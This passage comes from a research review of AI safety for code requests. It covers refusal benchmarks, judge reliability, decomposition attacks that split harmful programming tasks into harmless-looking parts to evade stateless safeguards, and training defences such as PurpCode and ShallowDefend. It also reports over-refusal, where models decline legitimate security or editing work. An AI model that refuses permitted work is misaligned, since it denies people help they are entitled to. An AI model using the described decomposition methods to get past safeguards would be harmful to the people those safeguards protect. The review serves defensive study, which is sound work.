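Most researchers have another model label the answers, because a test produces thousands of them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 5,203 answers, including its own, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 269. GPT-4 identified all 60 real refusals but also counted five other answers as refusals, so the published refusal rates are probably slightly too high. Its labels matched the researchers' on 237 of the 269 answers, or 88%, though Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%. Most mismatches were unclear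 answers that GPT-4 had labelled harmful. Errors of this size could not produce a 29-point gap between words and code.

Other judges do worse. Young and Moody report that in a check on 300 answers for MalwareBench, GPT-4o agreed with human experts about 80.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 67.3%. Two tests may therefore produce different results because they use different judges.

Researchers can measure how consistently several judges label the same answers with a statistic known as Fleiss' kappa:

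κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the average share of pairs of judges who give an answer the same label, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how common each label is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance matters most when refusals are rare, as they are for malicious code. Suppose judges label 90% of answers as compliance and 10% as refusals, and any two judges agree on 90% of answers. Two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers, because most answers would get the same label. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

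None of the thirteen collections reports this kind of statistic. The omission is less serious for Guo and colleagues' execution tests, because a script that checks whether a file still exists does not have to interpret an answer. Where a model or a person has to decide whether a half-hearted reply counts as a refusal, nobody knows how much the reported rate depends on who decides.

### Newer models and real conversations

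More recent tests suggest that models newer than those of 2024 still have this weakness. In JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of seven models working as coding agents, the agents accepted 61% of malicious requests made in words, while attacks that began from one partly written program succeeded about 71% of the time, according to Young and Moody. The Alan Turing Institute reported in 2026 that newer models gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 direct requests and to all 816 requests made inside a coding workflow.

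Benchmark prompts are artificial and may differ from what real users ask for. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues studied 82,843 real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in which ChatGPT had produced code. They report the results in *WildCode Revisited*, an extended version of a paper they presented in November 2025. They gave the opening requests from 1,126 of these conversations to five other models, mainly to study how secure the resulting code was, but some models refused requests for which ChatGPT had written a program.

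The two Cohere models refused more often than the others, typically when a request involved malicious code or ethical risks, and Alibaba's Qwen model refused least. Khanmohammadi and colleagues see the Cohere models' higher rate as a sign of stronger ethical alignment. That may be right, but confirming it would require knowing how many of the refused requests were actually harmful. The sample also leaves out every conversation in which ChatGPT never supplied any code, which probably removes many of the most blatantly harmful requests.

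The conversations contained about two pieces of code each on average, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues take as a sign that real users often ask for refinements after the first answer. Most of the benchmarks in Young and Moody's review send a single message and score the reply, so their scores may be a poor guide to whether a model refuses when a user rewords the request and tries again.

### Harmless requests in the same form

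MPT-7B, a small open model, had the highest refusal rate for code prompts in Chen and colleagues' test, at 33.5%, although it ranked only seventh for requests in words. It may have been unusually good at recognising malicious programs, or it may have refused a third of all code prompts, including harmless ones such as homework. Chen and colleagues describe no harmless prompts that could show which explanation is right.

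A useful test includes both harmful and harmless requests, so that it can measure the harm gap, which is the difference between their refusal rates. Suppose two office chatbots each refuse to complete 40% of the unfinished programs that would print the secret seating plan. The first also refuses 35% of unfinished programs that would print the lunch menu, while the second refuses none of them, so their harm gaps are 5 and 40 points. The first chatbot refuses mostly because the programs are unfinished, and training it to refuse more of them could make it useless for programming without making it much better at protecting the secret.

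The harmless requests must have the same form as the harmful ones. If the first chatbot's developers tested it only on harmless requests written as sentences, they might find almost no mistaken refusals and conclude that it recognised forbidden code well. To measure how much a change of form weakens a model's judgment, they would need to subtract the harm gap for code from the harm gap for sentences, using matching tasks.

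Young and Moody note that JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless counterparts, and that CyberSecEval 2 measures how often models refuse harmless security questions that resemble harmful ones. Neither benchmark includes harmless unfinished programs to compare with Chen and colleagues' completion prompts.

Such programs are hard to write. If a harmless program looks nothing like the malicious ones, the test is too easy, since a model could pass by reacting to length or vocabulary. If it looks exactly like them, there may be no correct answer, as with the file-copying routine described earlier. Useful test cases use two programs that share most of their code, but whose already written lines show what each one is for.

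## How harmless parts add up to a refused whole

The lines already written in a program can show what it is for. Splitting the request removes most of that evidence, for example when someone asks the office chatbot for the seating program one step at a time.

### A formal definition

Let *h* be a forbidden aim and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ the requests that a user sends. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack by two conditions:

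*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The requests achieve the aim together, and none of them achieves it alone.

A part could meet this definition and still look suspicious, for example if it mentioned hiding something from the guest of honour. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, add conditions that rule out such easy cases. The service must refuse the whole task when asked directly, the requester's own model must be unable to complete it unaided, and each part must be a request that a safeguard ought to allow if it sees nothing else. Sun and colleagues treat a task as a list of pieces of functionality, and count it as achieved once one party has received answers that cover the whole list.

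Safe parts can make an unsafe whole because many results need several things at once. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the example of a trip to Paris, where a system can issue an itinerary only after someone has booked both a flight and a hotel. If itineraries were forbidden, an assistant that only books flights and one that only books hotels would each pass a separate check, because neither could produce an itinerary alone, but together they could.

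In Spera's notation, cl(*A*) is everything that a system can reach from a starting set of abilities *A*. If the abilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ jointly produce the forbidden result *f*, then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on a related checking method, presents this as the first formal proof for AI capabilities. He acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old, and the proof is short enough for anyone to check. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe as a group. Spera found that joint requirements are common in ordinary work, appearing in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools. That figure does not measure how often harmful aims can be divided.

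### Why a better classifier does not help

If the guest of honour and a caterer send the same sentence about joining two columns, a stateless safeguard receives the same input both times, so it blocks each of them with the same probability, *p*. Setting *p* to 0 lets the part through, and setting it to 1 blocks everyone who sends it. Any value in between reduces one of these losses only by increasing the other.

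A better classifier would estimate more accurately how likely such a request is to belong to a forbidden task, but it would still give every sender the same estimate. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to join two columns and one of them wants the seating plan. A perfect classifier would correctly give each request a probability of 1 in 10,000, which doesn't help identify that person. Small differences in wording help little, since that person can ask in the same words as everyone else.

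The defender does not have to block every part, because a task fails if one necessary piece is missing. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. Sun and colleagues derive an exact trade-off from this. For each protected task *h*, let *d*ₕ be the number of honest requests for its least requested piece, and let *D* be the sum of these numbers over all tasks. Let *B* be the number of honest requests that the defender is willing to block. If the attacker tries each piece once, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the honest ones for the same piece, the lowest success rate that the defender can guarantee across all tasks is

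max{0, 1 − *B*/*D*}

Suppose 1,000 honest users ask the office chatbot how to read a spreadsheet, 500 ask how to sort names and 200 ask how to join columns. If the seating plan is the only thing to protect, *D* is 200. If the chatbot blocked 100 of the honest requests about joining columns, the guest of honour would still have a 50% chance of success. To reduce that chance to zero, it would have to block all 200.

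The limit also applies to a defender who has a complete record of past requests and knows exactly what each one provides. A record helps only if something in it links one person's requests, which is why *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates defences on a user's whole stream of queries.

Sun and colleagues assembled 91 programming tasks that models refuse, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. Even a defender who knew what every request provided would have had to deny 2.23% of the harmless requests to disrupt a quarter of the tasks, and 17.54% to disrupt them all. The researchers had models generate the harmless requests, so these percentages depend on how many they kept for each piece, not on what real users ask. If they had kept exactly one for each of the 365 pieces, the defender would have had to deny 24.93% of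 the harmless requests to disrupt every task.

These percentages cover only honest users who want the pieces in question. If such requests made up 1% of a service's honest traffic, denying 17.54% of them would affect about 0.18% of all honest requests. The whole burden would fall on the programmers who need those functions. A real service would also have far more than 91 tasks to protect. Each new task generally adds another piece to block, although blocking one piece can cover several tasks that share it.

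### Limiting what the answers reveal

If no single answer is harmful, a safeguard could limit how much a person learns from all the answers together. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that people can combine permissible outputs into forbidden ones, so developers should treat censorship as a security problem instead of relying on better classifiers. Some of the same researchers then defined such a limit in measurable terms in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024).

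Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem with data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people in a dataset by removing their names, but the remaining details, combined, could still identify someone. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published answers reveal little about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues want a similar limit on how much forbidden knowledge a chatbot's answers reveal.

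Their measure compares how strongly a requester believes the forbidden answer before and after using the model. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the requester gave to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage, here in bits, is

*L* = *p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. The factor *p*₁ gives less weight to growth that leaves the requester unsure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% therefore counts for a hundredth as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, although both are ninefold increases. If a question has several forbidden answers, the total leakage is the sum of the leakages for each answer.

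A censorship mechanism is a rule that can change the model's answers before the user receives them. It satisfies the limit (*k*, ε) if the expected leakage over *k* interactions is at most ε. This must hold for any questions the user chooses and for every starting belief in a set the developer specifies.

Nobody could check every possible combination of *k* questions, so Glukhov and colleagues limit how much each answer leaks and then bound the total. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. They argue that this term is zero when the facts fully determine each answer. To limit the total, a developer therefore has to divide it among the answers, so each answer can leak less as *k* grows.

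The mechanism that they propose returns the model's real answer with probability *t*, and otherwise a safe reply such as an empty one. It uses

*t* = min(ε / *L*max, 1)

where ε is the limit for one answer and *L*max is the most that one unprotected answer could leak. An empty reply is useless to an honest user, so on average that user receives only the fraction *t* of the model's normal usefulness.

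### A secret with sixteen values

A simpler version of the calculation uses Shannon information, which measures, in bits, how much an answer reduces uncertainty. If the guest of honour knows only that the party has 16 tables, each equally likely to be hers, her uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Each of 16 tables has a different combination of four features: it is round or square, by the window or the wall, on the left or the right, and has red or white flowers. A truthful answer about one feature halves the possibilities, giving 1 bit of information. A florist or a waiter might reasonably ask any one of the four questions, but the four answers together identify the table.

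Now suppose the organisers allow the chatbot to reveal only 1 bit in total. Divided evenly, that leaves 0.25 bit per answer. The chatbot could meet the limit by giving the wrong answer at random with probability *f*, which leaves each answer with

*I*(*f*) = 1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)

bits. Setting this to 0.25 gives *f* ≈ 0.21, so the chatbot would have to falsify about 21% of its answers. A florist with an honest question about the flowers would be misled about one time in five. If the same limit had to cover eight answers, the chatbot would have to falsify about 29%.

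A total limit of one bit also protects the secret less well than it may seem to. If the guest assumes all four answers are true, she identifies her table about 38% of the time, compared with 6% by guessing at random. The limit applies to the average reduction in her uncertainty, not to her chance of being right.

Glukhov and colleagues' mechanism gives empty replies instead of false ones. Every real answer is true and reveals a full bit, so the chatbot can give one only a quarter of the time. The guest's chance of naming the right table falls to about 15%, again with 1 bit revealed on average. The chatbot misleads nobody, but it leaves the florist without an answer 75% of the time.

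The measure used by Glukhov and colleagues also differs from Shannon information because it counts only movement towards forbidden answers, not every change in belief. If the guest became certain of the wrong table, her uncertainty would fall by 4 bits, but their measure would record no leakage. This makes sense for a safeguard, since the organisers do not mind if she believes something false.

The paper's measure also rises by more with each true answer. The first raises the guest's belief in the right table from 1/16 to 1/8, which counts as only 0.125 bit. The total is 0.5 bit after two answers, 1.5 after three and 4 after all four. A developer who rated every answer by what it tells a beginner would expect four answers to leak 0.5 bit, an eighth of the real total. The limit therefore has to cover someone who already knows the other three features, for whom the last answer leaks a full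 bit. If the developer leaves such people out of the set of starting beliefs, the guarantee fails.

Setting *t* for real requests would require a list of the forbidden answers, a range of plausible starting beliefs and an estimate of how every possible reply would change those beliefs. For a harmful program, the forbidden answers would include every text that contains a working version. Glukhov and colleagues offer their mechanism as an illustration of what a guarantee could look like, and nobody could simply add it to a coding assistant.

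They also prove a more general result: any mechanism that meets the limit restricts what an honest user can learn, and the restriction is tightest when the knowledge the user wants is close to the forbidden knowledge. A computer security professional could therefore lose a great deal, while a poet would lose little.

### Whether the requester can use the parts

In their trade-off, Sun and colleagues count a task as achieved as soon as the requester holds every piece, so that a defence gets no credit for the requester's mistakes. This is sensible for a guarantee, but someone with every piece may still fail to make them work together.

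To prepare the test tasks, the researchers screened 491 programming tasks that a model could, in principle, divide into parts. Only 262 (53%) produced a working program once the service had answered each part and the requester's model had joined the answers. In the rest, a piece or the assembled program did not work. Each part was requested only once, so a person who could test the code and ask again would probably have completed more.

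*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides older evidence on the requester's ability. The researchers paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that seldom refused, and tested whether the pair could write code with a deliberate security flaw. Across 300 cases, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The capable model never had to produce a harmful answer, so it would have appeared safe if tested alone.

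The weaker model made a large difference to the result:

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Result with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The last column comes closest to measuring uplift, because it leaves out what the weaker model could do anyway. Llama 2 70B gained the most, since it could use the help but could hardly do the task alone. The smaller Llama models gained much less, perhaps because they could not use the help well. Mixtral gained little because it already succeeded in a quarter of the cases alone. Jones and colleagues expect the risk to grow as both weak and strong models improve. The success rate may well grow, but the protected model's contribution to it could shrink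 once freely available models can do the whole task themselves.

Dividing a task also lowered the success rate when a single model did all the parts. In tests by Jones and colleagues, Mistral's rate fell from 24.3% to 17.0% and Mixtral's from 25.3% to 16.3%. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the code and because the programming questions were artificial, though neither problem is likely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

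*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in newer models and calls it "capability laundering". With help from GPT-5.5, one local model completed 8 of 14 security tasks that it had failed alone, while a smaller one completed only 2 of 21.

### Split tasks given to agents

DecompBench tests what happens when an agent carries out the parts itself. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built it from 253 harmful tasks, partly because real attackers had already begun to divide their work this way. The agents work in a simulated office with databases, file storage, messaging and a code repository. Each task has three to nine parts, six on average.

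To check that the parts were harmless, the researchers gave each one, without the rest of its task, to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to label unsafe text. The guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts benign. Human labels for 150 parts matched the guard models' labels in 94.7% to 98.7% of cases.

Even if most parts pass a filter, a smaller share of whole tasks will, because every part has to pass. If the flagged parts were spread at random, between 15% and 19% of six-part tasks would contain at least one. A filter that judges each part separately could interrupt some of these tasks, at least until the requester reworded the flagged part.

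Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They cleared the conversation after every part so that the agent had no record of earlier parts. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Refusal rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
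| Tasks fully completed, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The agents could recognise most of these tasks as harmful when they saw them whole, but not when they saw only parts. The test removed every record of earlier requests, so it confirms that stateless safeguards are weak but does not measure how well stateful ones work.

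Splitting tasks raises completion partly by reducing refusals and partly because smaller steps are easier to carry out. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%. If it had attempted the refused tasks and succeeded at the same rate as on the others, it would have completed about 21%. It completed 32.0% of the split tasks, so the remaining 11 points probably came from the easier steps. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a weak model modified not to refuse, and it completed none of them despite refusing none.

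*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on illicit tasks using STING, an automated test that spreads each task over several turns and allows repeated attempts. Agents scored up to 107.1% higher under STING than when a single prompt made the whole request.

### Errors and tasks that do not divide

In 67.9% to 97.2% of failures on DecompBench's split tasks, depending on the agent, the agent tried to do the work and got something wrong rather than refusing. A company that counted these failures as protection would lose that protection as its agents became more reliable.

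Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent fall in success as the number of parts increased. A fall would be expected if every step were equally likely to work, independently of the others. If each step worked 90% of the time, for example, 53% of six-step tasks would succeed, compared with 39% of nine-step tasks. Longer tasks may have had simpler steps, or a task's difficulty may have depended more on the software involved than on the number of parts.

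More capable models did not always complete more of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers read the records and attributed this to overthinking, but they ran each of the larger models only once.

These rates may overstate what someone could achieve by collecting pieces of code from a chatbot. DecompBench's agents work in a shared environment, where files saved in one step remain available in the next, so the requester isn't needed for much of the joining. A chatbot user has to make the pieces fit by hand. But code is easier to test than most kinds of advice. A programmer who joins two functions incorrectly usually gets an error message and can ask an innocent question about it.

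Some tasks cannot be divided into harmless parts. In Sun and colleagues' terms, such a task has at least one necessary piece that a safeguard should refuse even when it sees nothing else. A stateless safeguard can still prevent the task by refusing that piece, if the requester cannot supply it. Jones and colleagues note that people find some tasks hard to divide by hand, so a particular requester may be unable to divide a task that is divisible in principle.

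Nobody seems to have measured what share of real harmful tasks can be divided. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible, and Sun and colleagues gave each of theirs between two and six separate outputs. A comparison in *Hidden in Plain Sight* suggests that this choice affects refusal rates. Three agents refused between 1.8% and 6.2% of DecompBench's tasks after division, but between 7.4% and 24.4% of those in MT-AgentRisk, which spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. The two tests differ in other ways, but the higher rates would make sense if tasks not designed for division more often leave a recognisably harmful part.

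## Training models to judge what code is for

A split request hides its purpose from a safeguard that reads one message at a time. But a chatbot usually receives the earlier messages along with the newest one, so it may have evidence of the purpose even when no single message reveals it. Developers have tried to train models to use that evidence, so that refusals depend on what the code would do. They also have to keep the models useful to programmers whose honest requests look much the same.

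### Learning from conversations that turn harmful

Young and Moody singled out the MOCHA collection for its coverage of multi-turn conversations. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (*MoCHA*, 2025) built it from 387 short descriptions of malicious software in 13 categories, such as ransomware and spyware. They used a language model to turn these into 1,821 direct requests, 5,430 disguised requests that each fit in one message, and 3,601 conversations that split a task into at most five steps. A label at each step rates how harmful the conversation has become, on a four-level scale from benign to malicious.

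MOCHA's conversations are easier to judge than a pure split request, in which no part reveals the aim, because many of them become more openly harmful as they go on. Even so, the 20 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, mostly from 2024, refused between 2.5% and 54.5% of the test prompts. Refusal rates were lower for conversations than for single messages, by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

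The scoring rule may have widened that gap. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it gave any code or guidance, even partial, that could help with a malicious task. If they applied this rule to the early steps of a conversation, some of the failures would be help that a good assistant should give.

The researchers then trained nine open models on about 10,000 MOCHA prompts and 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Refusal rates on MOCHA's test prompts rose by about 25 percentage points on average, and the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. Instructing the models to reject malicious requests, without this training, raised the average by only 3.5 points.

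Some of the improvement carried over to a category missing from the training data. Zhou and colleagues had left out logic bombs, which are programs that wait for a trigger before doing damage. Refusals of requests in that category rose by 22.9 points on average, compared with 27.7 points on the test set drawn from all categories.

The paper also reports a gain of "up to 32.4%" on other researchers' test sets. This is the published average gain, in percentage points, on MaliciousGPT, a set of a few dozen prompts. It appears to be too high, because the results listed for the nine models average 25.2 points. Dividing their total by seven instead of nine would produce the published number. The same mistake seems to affect the result for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which includes unfinished malicious programs. The published gain is 28.1 points, but the nine results average 21.8. That is still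 a substantial improvement on prompts that the models had not trained on.

Coding ability changed little. On two standard sets of programming exercises, the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt fell by 0.9 percentage points on average. The smallest model lost the most, at 3.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.3.

However, ordinary exercises cannot show whether a model has begun to refuse legitimate security work. The harmful half of the training data was full of talk about malware, while the harmless half consisted of generic coding tasks, so a model could do well on both by refusing any request that mentions malware. Campbell and colleagues found that models mistakenly refuse requests from people who defend computer systems, and this shortcut would add to those refusals.

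### Written rules and reasoning

A refusal example shows a model what to decline but not why. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) taught a coding model written rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. They wanted the model to decline to help with attacks and to write code without security weaknesses. Several of the researchers also worked on MOCHA.

The rules forbid code that could enable an attack, insecure code, and explanations of how to carry out an attack. They allow harmless scripts, secure code and general explanations of security. A request counts as malicious if the result could enable harmful activity in most contexts, so the model must consider the likely consequences of the code. The rules also include a warning that malicious intent may emerge over several turns. One rule could hinder honest work because it forbids identifying weaknesses in code,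 which programmers do whenever they review a colleague's program.

Before answering, the model works out the user's main goal and looks for signs of deception, such as a false claim that the code is for teaching. It then checks the request and any code that came with it, including the comments. If it finds no obvious problem, it plans an answer and checks each part for risks. It can then answer fully, refuse, or help with only the safe part of the request.

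This procedure might be especially useful for unfinished code. If the office chatbot received half a function that prints the seating plan, it would first have to describe the function's purpose in a sentence, which is the form that safety training covers best. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The training has two stages. In the first, which the researchers call rule learning, a model receives the rules and writes eight answers to each of about 32,000 prompts. Automated checks then look for insecure code, help with attacks, wrong results and needless refusals. The researchers keep at most one passing answer per prompt and train the model to imitate it. During this training the model sees only a short reminder of the rules, so it has to learn to recall the details.

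The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. If the answers receive the rewards *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, then answer *i* has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

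An answer normally earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. With this rule alone, the model learned that it could avoid insecure code by writing no code, so Liu and colleagues gave refusals only 0.8 on tasks that test for secure code.

For example, suppose the model answers such a task four times, with one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The refusal scores above the average of 0.45, so training makes it more likely. Once the model has improved, it might write three secure programs and one refusal. The average is then 0.95, so training makes the refusal less likely, even though its reward is still 0.8.

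The finished model, PurpCode-32B, gave safe answers to 99.2% of 1,000 requests for help with attacks. This is weak evidence for the method, because all five models in the comparison scored at least 96.8%. A harder test used 1,000 conversations in which university teams had tried to break a smaller version of PurpCode. PurpCode-32B responded safely in 98.2% of them, and the other models in 91.8% to 96.4%.

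Liu and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with two sets of harmless requests. The CyberSecEval set has 750 requests that could look like attempted attacks. PurpCode-32B answered 92.7% of them appropriately, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.5% for Qwen3-32B. The other set, XSCode, has 589 short coding requests that contain security vocabulary. PurpCode-32B scored 93.5% and the next best models scored 87.6%. XSCode counts an answer as successful only if its code is also secure, so part of PurpCode's lead may come from writing more secure code rather than from refusing less.

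Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages more clearly in a controlled comparison that started each time from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. They also tried SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier methods for teaching models to write secure code.

| Training | Safe answers to attack requests | Appropriate answers to the 750 harmless requests | Coding exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
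| None added | 99.1% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 99.5% | 26.3% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 82.5% | 94.3% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode, rule learning only | 99.1% | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| PurpCode, both stages | 96.2% | 97.9% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder had the best safety score but failed on almost three-quarters of the harmless requests, which testing only on attacks would have missed.

PurpCode's main benefit here was fewer mistaken refusals, since the starting model already handled nearly all the attack requests safely. Its safety score fell by 2.9 points during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to randomness and report a slight improvement in the 32B model. The drop represents 29 more unsafe answers out of 1,000, too many to dismiss as sampling noise, although another training run might not repeat it. When the researchers chose the reinforcement learning prompts by a different method,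 the model gave safe answers to 99.2% of the attack requests but answered only 93.5% of the harmless ones. This looks like a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but this second version was less safe in the university teams' conversations.

Rule learning alone also made the 32B model refuse far too many of the 750 harmless requests. The finished model's score suggests that reinforcement learning largely corrected this.

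PurpCode was weaker against attacks that unfolded over several turns. The 32B model resisted 99.8% of plain harmful requests but 87.8% of automated multi-turn attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1% of the multi-turn attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single messages.

### Deciding before the reply

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to whole conversations. Before each reply, their model writes a line about the user's likely intent and the possible harm, then another stating whether it will comply or refuse. The reply follows from that decision. The method takes advantage of shallow alignment, since the first words of an answer strongly influence the rest.

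In one version of the training, each conversation is labelled harmful or harmless according to its source, which the researchers already know to be one or the other, so the reward can be calculated without a judge. The model earns 1 if its last decision matches the label and it also writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. In the other version, a second model judges the reply, and the trained model has a third option of steering the user towards something safe. Both versions reward only the final turn, because the earlier turns of an attack often look innocent.

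Ma and colleagues trained two small models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The table gives the models' average safety on five multi-turn tests, one of which uses human-written attacks, and their refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts.

| Model and reward | Safe replies, all five tests | Safe replies, handwritten attacks | Refusals, XSTest (harmless) | Refusals, XSB (harmless) |
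|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, label reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, label reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The training improves safety greatly, but it also makes models refuse more harmless requests. Ma and colleagues describe over-refusal as "somewhat higher", although Qwen's refusals of harmless XSB prompts more than tripled with the label reward. The harmless training conversations came from a general collection of chats. If few of them resembled attacks, the model had little chance to learn to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful.

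The researchers removed the lines one at a time in Llama to see which mattered. Removing the decision line left the model less safe against handwritten attacks than before any training. Removing the line about intent reduced safety much less but increased over-refusal. Writing down the user's intent seems to help the model recognise honest requests, while committing to a decision makes it act on that judgement. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can detect harm without refusing.

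It is unclear how well the method would work for a coding assistant. Ma and colleagues ran no coding tests, and their attacks followed fixed scripts that did not adapt to the model's replies. The models kept their scores on general ability tests, but in those tests they completed plain text without the lines about intent and decision, so the scores are weak evidence of how the extra step affects everyday use.

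### Judging the answer instead of the request

When code is dual-use, like the file-copying routine, a model cannot tell an administrator from an intruder by reasoning about the request. OpenAI's safe-completions training avoids this problem by scoring the model's answer instead of judging the request, using a reward that multiplies the answer's helpfulness by its safety.

Suppose someone asks for a program that copies recently changed files to another computer without anyone noticing. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers.

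| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program exactly as requested | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A backup program that asks the owner for permission and keeps a visible log | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The backup program scores highest. It gives the administrator nearly everything a backup needs without giving the intruder secrecy. The model can give both people this answer without knowing which of them is asking.

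PurpCode's rules allow something similar by telling the model to help with the safe part of a request, and so does the safe redirection in one version of ShallowDefend. A reward that multiplies two scores can reflect how much useful help a partial answer contains, which a yes-or-no reward cannot.

The approach depends on finding a version of the program that is useful to honest people but much less useful to malicious ones. Sometimes no such version exists, because both uses need exactly the same lines of code. A skilled programmer may also be able to add whatever the model left out. The reward doesn't protect against split requests, because each answer is safe on its own.

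Partial answers also make refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that explains a security concept but leaves out the dangerous code has not refused. A judge applying a rule as strict as MOCHA's might still count the answer as a failure, even if the explanation gives an attacker almost no help.

### Over-refusal during ordinary editing

Programmers often change what they want as they work, which can look like an attacker gradually revealing a harmful aim. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on this kind of work in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They rewrote 792 legitimate coding tasks as three-turn conversations in which a user adds features, revises earlier instructions or reorganises the code. Each conversation ends with the same goal as the original task.

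None of the models refused the tasks when they came as a single request. In conversations where the user added features or revised instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the time and o3 refused 0.8%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that safely evaluates arithmetic, then refused when the user asked it to extend the function to run general Python scripts with the same protections. It had completed the equivalent task as a single request.

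A rate of 2.7% is about one refusal in 37 conversations. The tasks all involve known security weaknesses, so a programmer doing other kinds of work would probably get fewer refusals. But Rawal and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases and checked the matches by hand, so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

They suggest that models apply stricter safety filters as a conversation grows, but length alone may not be the reason. When two unrelated tasks came before the real one, six models wrote correct and secure code about as often as for single requests, with modest declines in some of the open models. That experiment did not measure refusals separately, so it cannot rule out length. Models may instead be reacting to the change between requests, since a request to run any script sounds more dangerous after a request to do arithmetic.

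Together, these results and MOCHA's suggest that spreading a task over several turns makes models refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, and both changes reduce the harm gap. The effect on harmful requests was much larger, but the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. A test with matched harmful and harmless coding conversations would show whether better training can make models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time.

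### What the model does not receive

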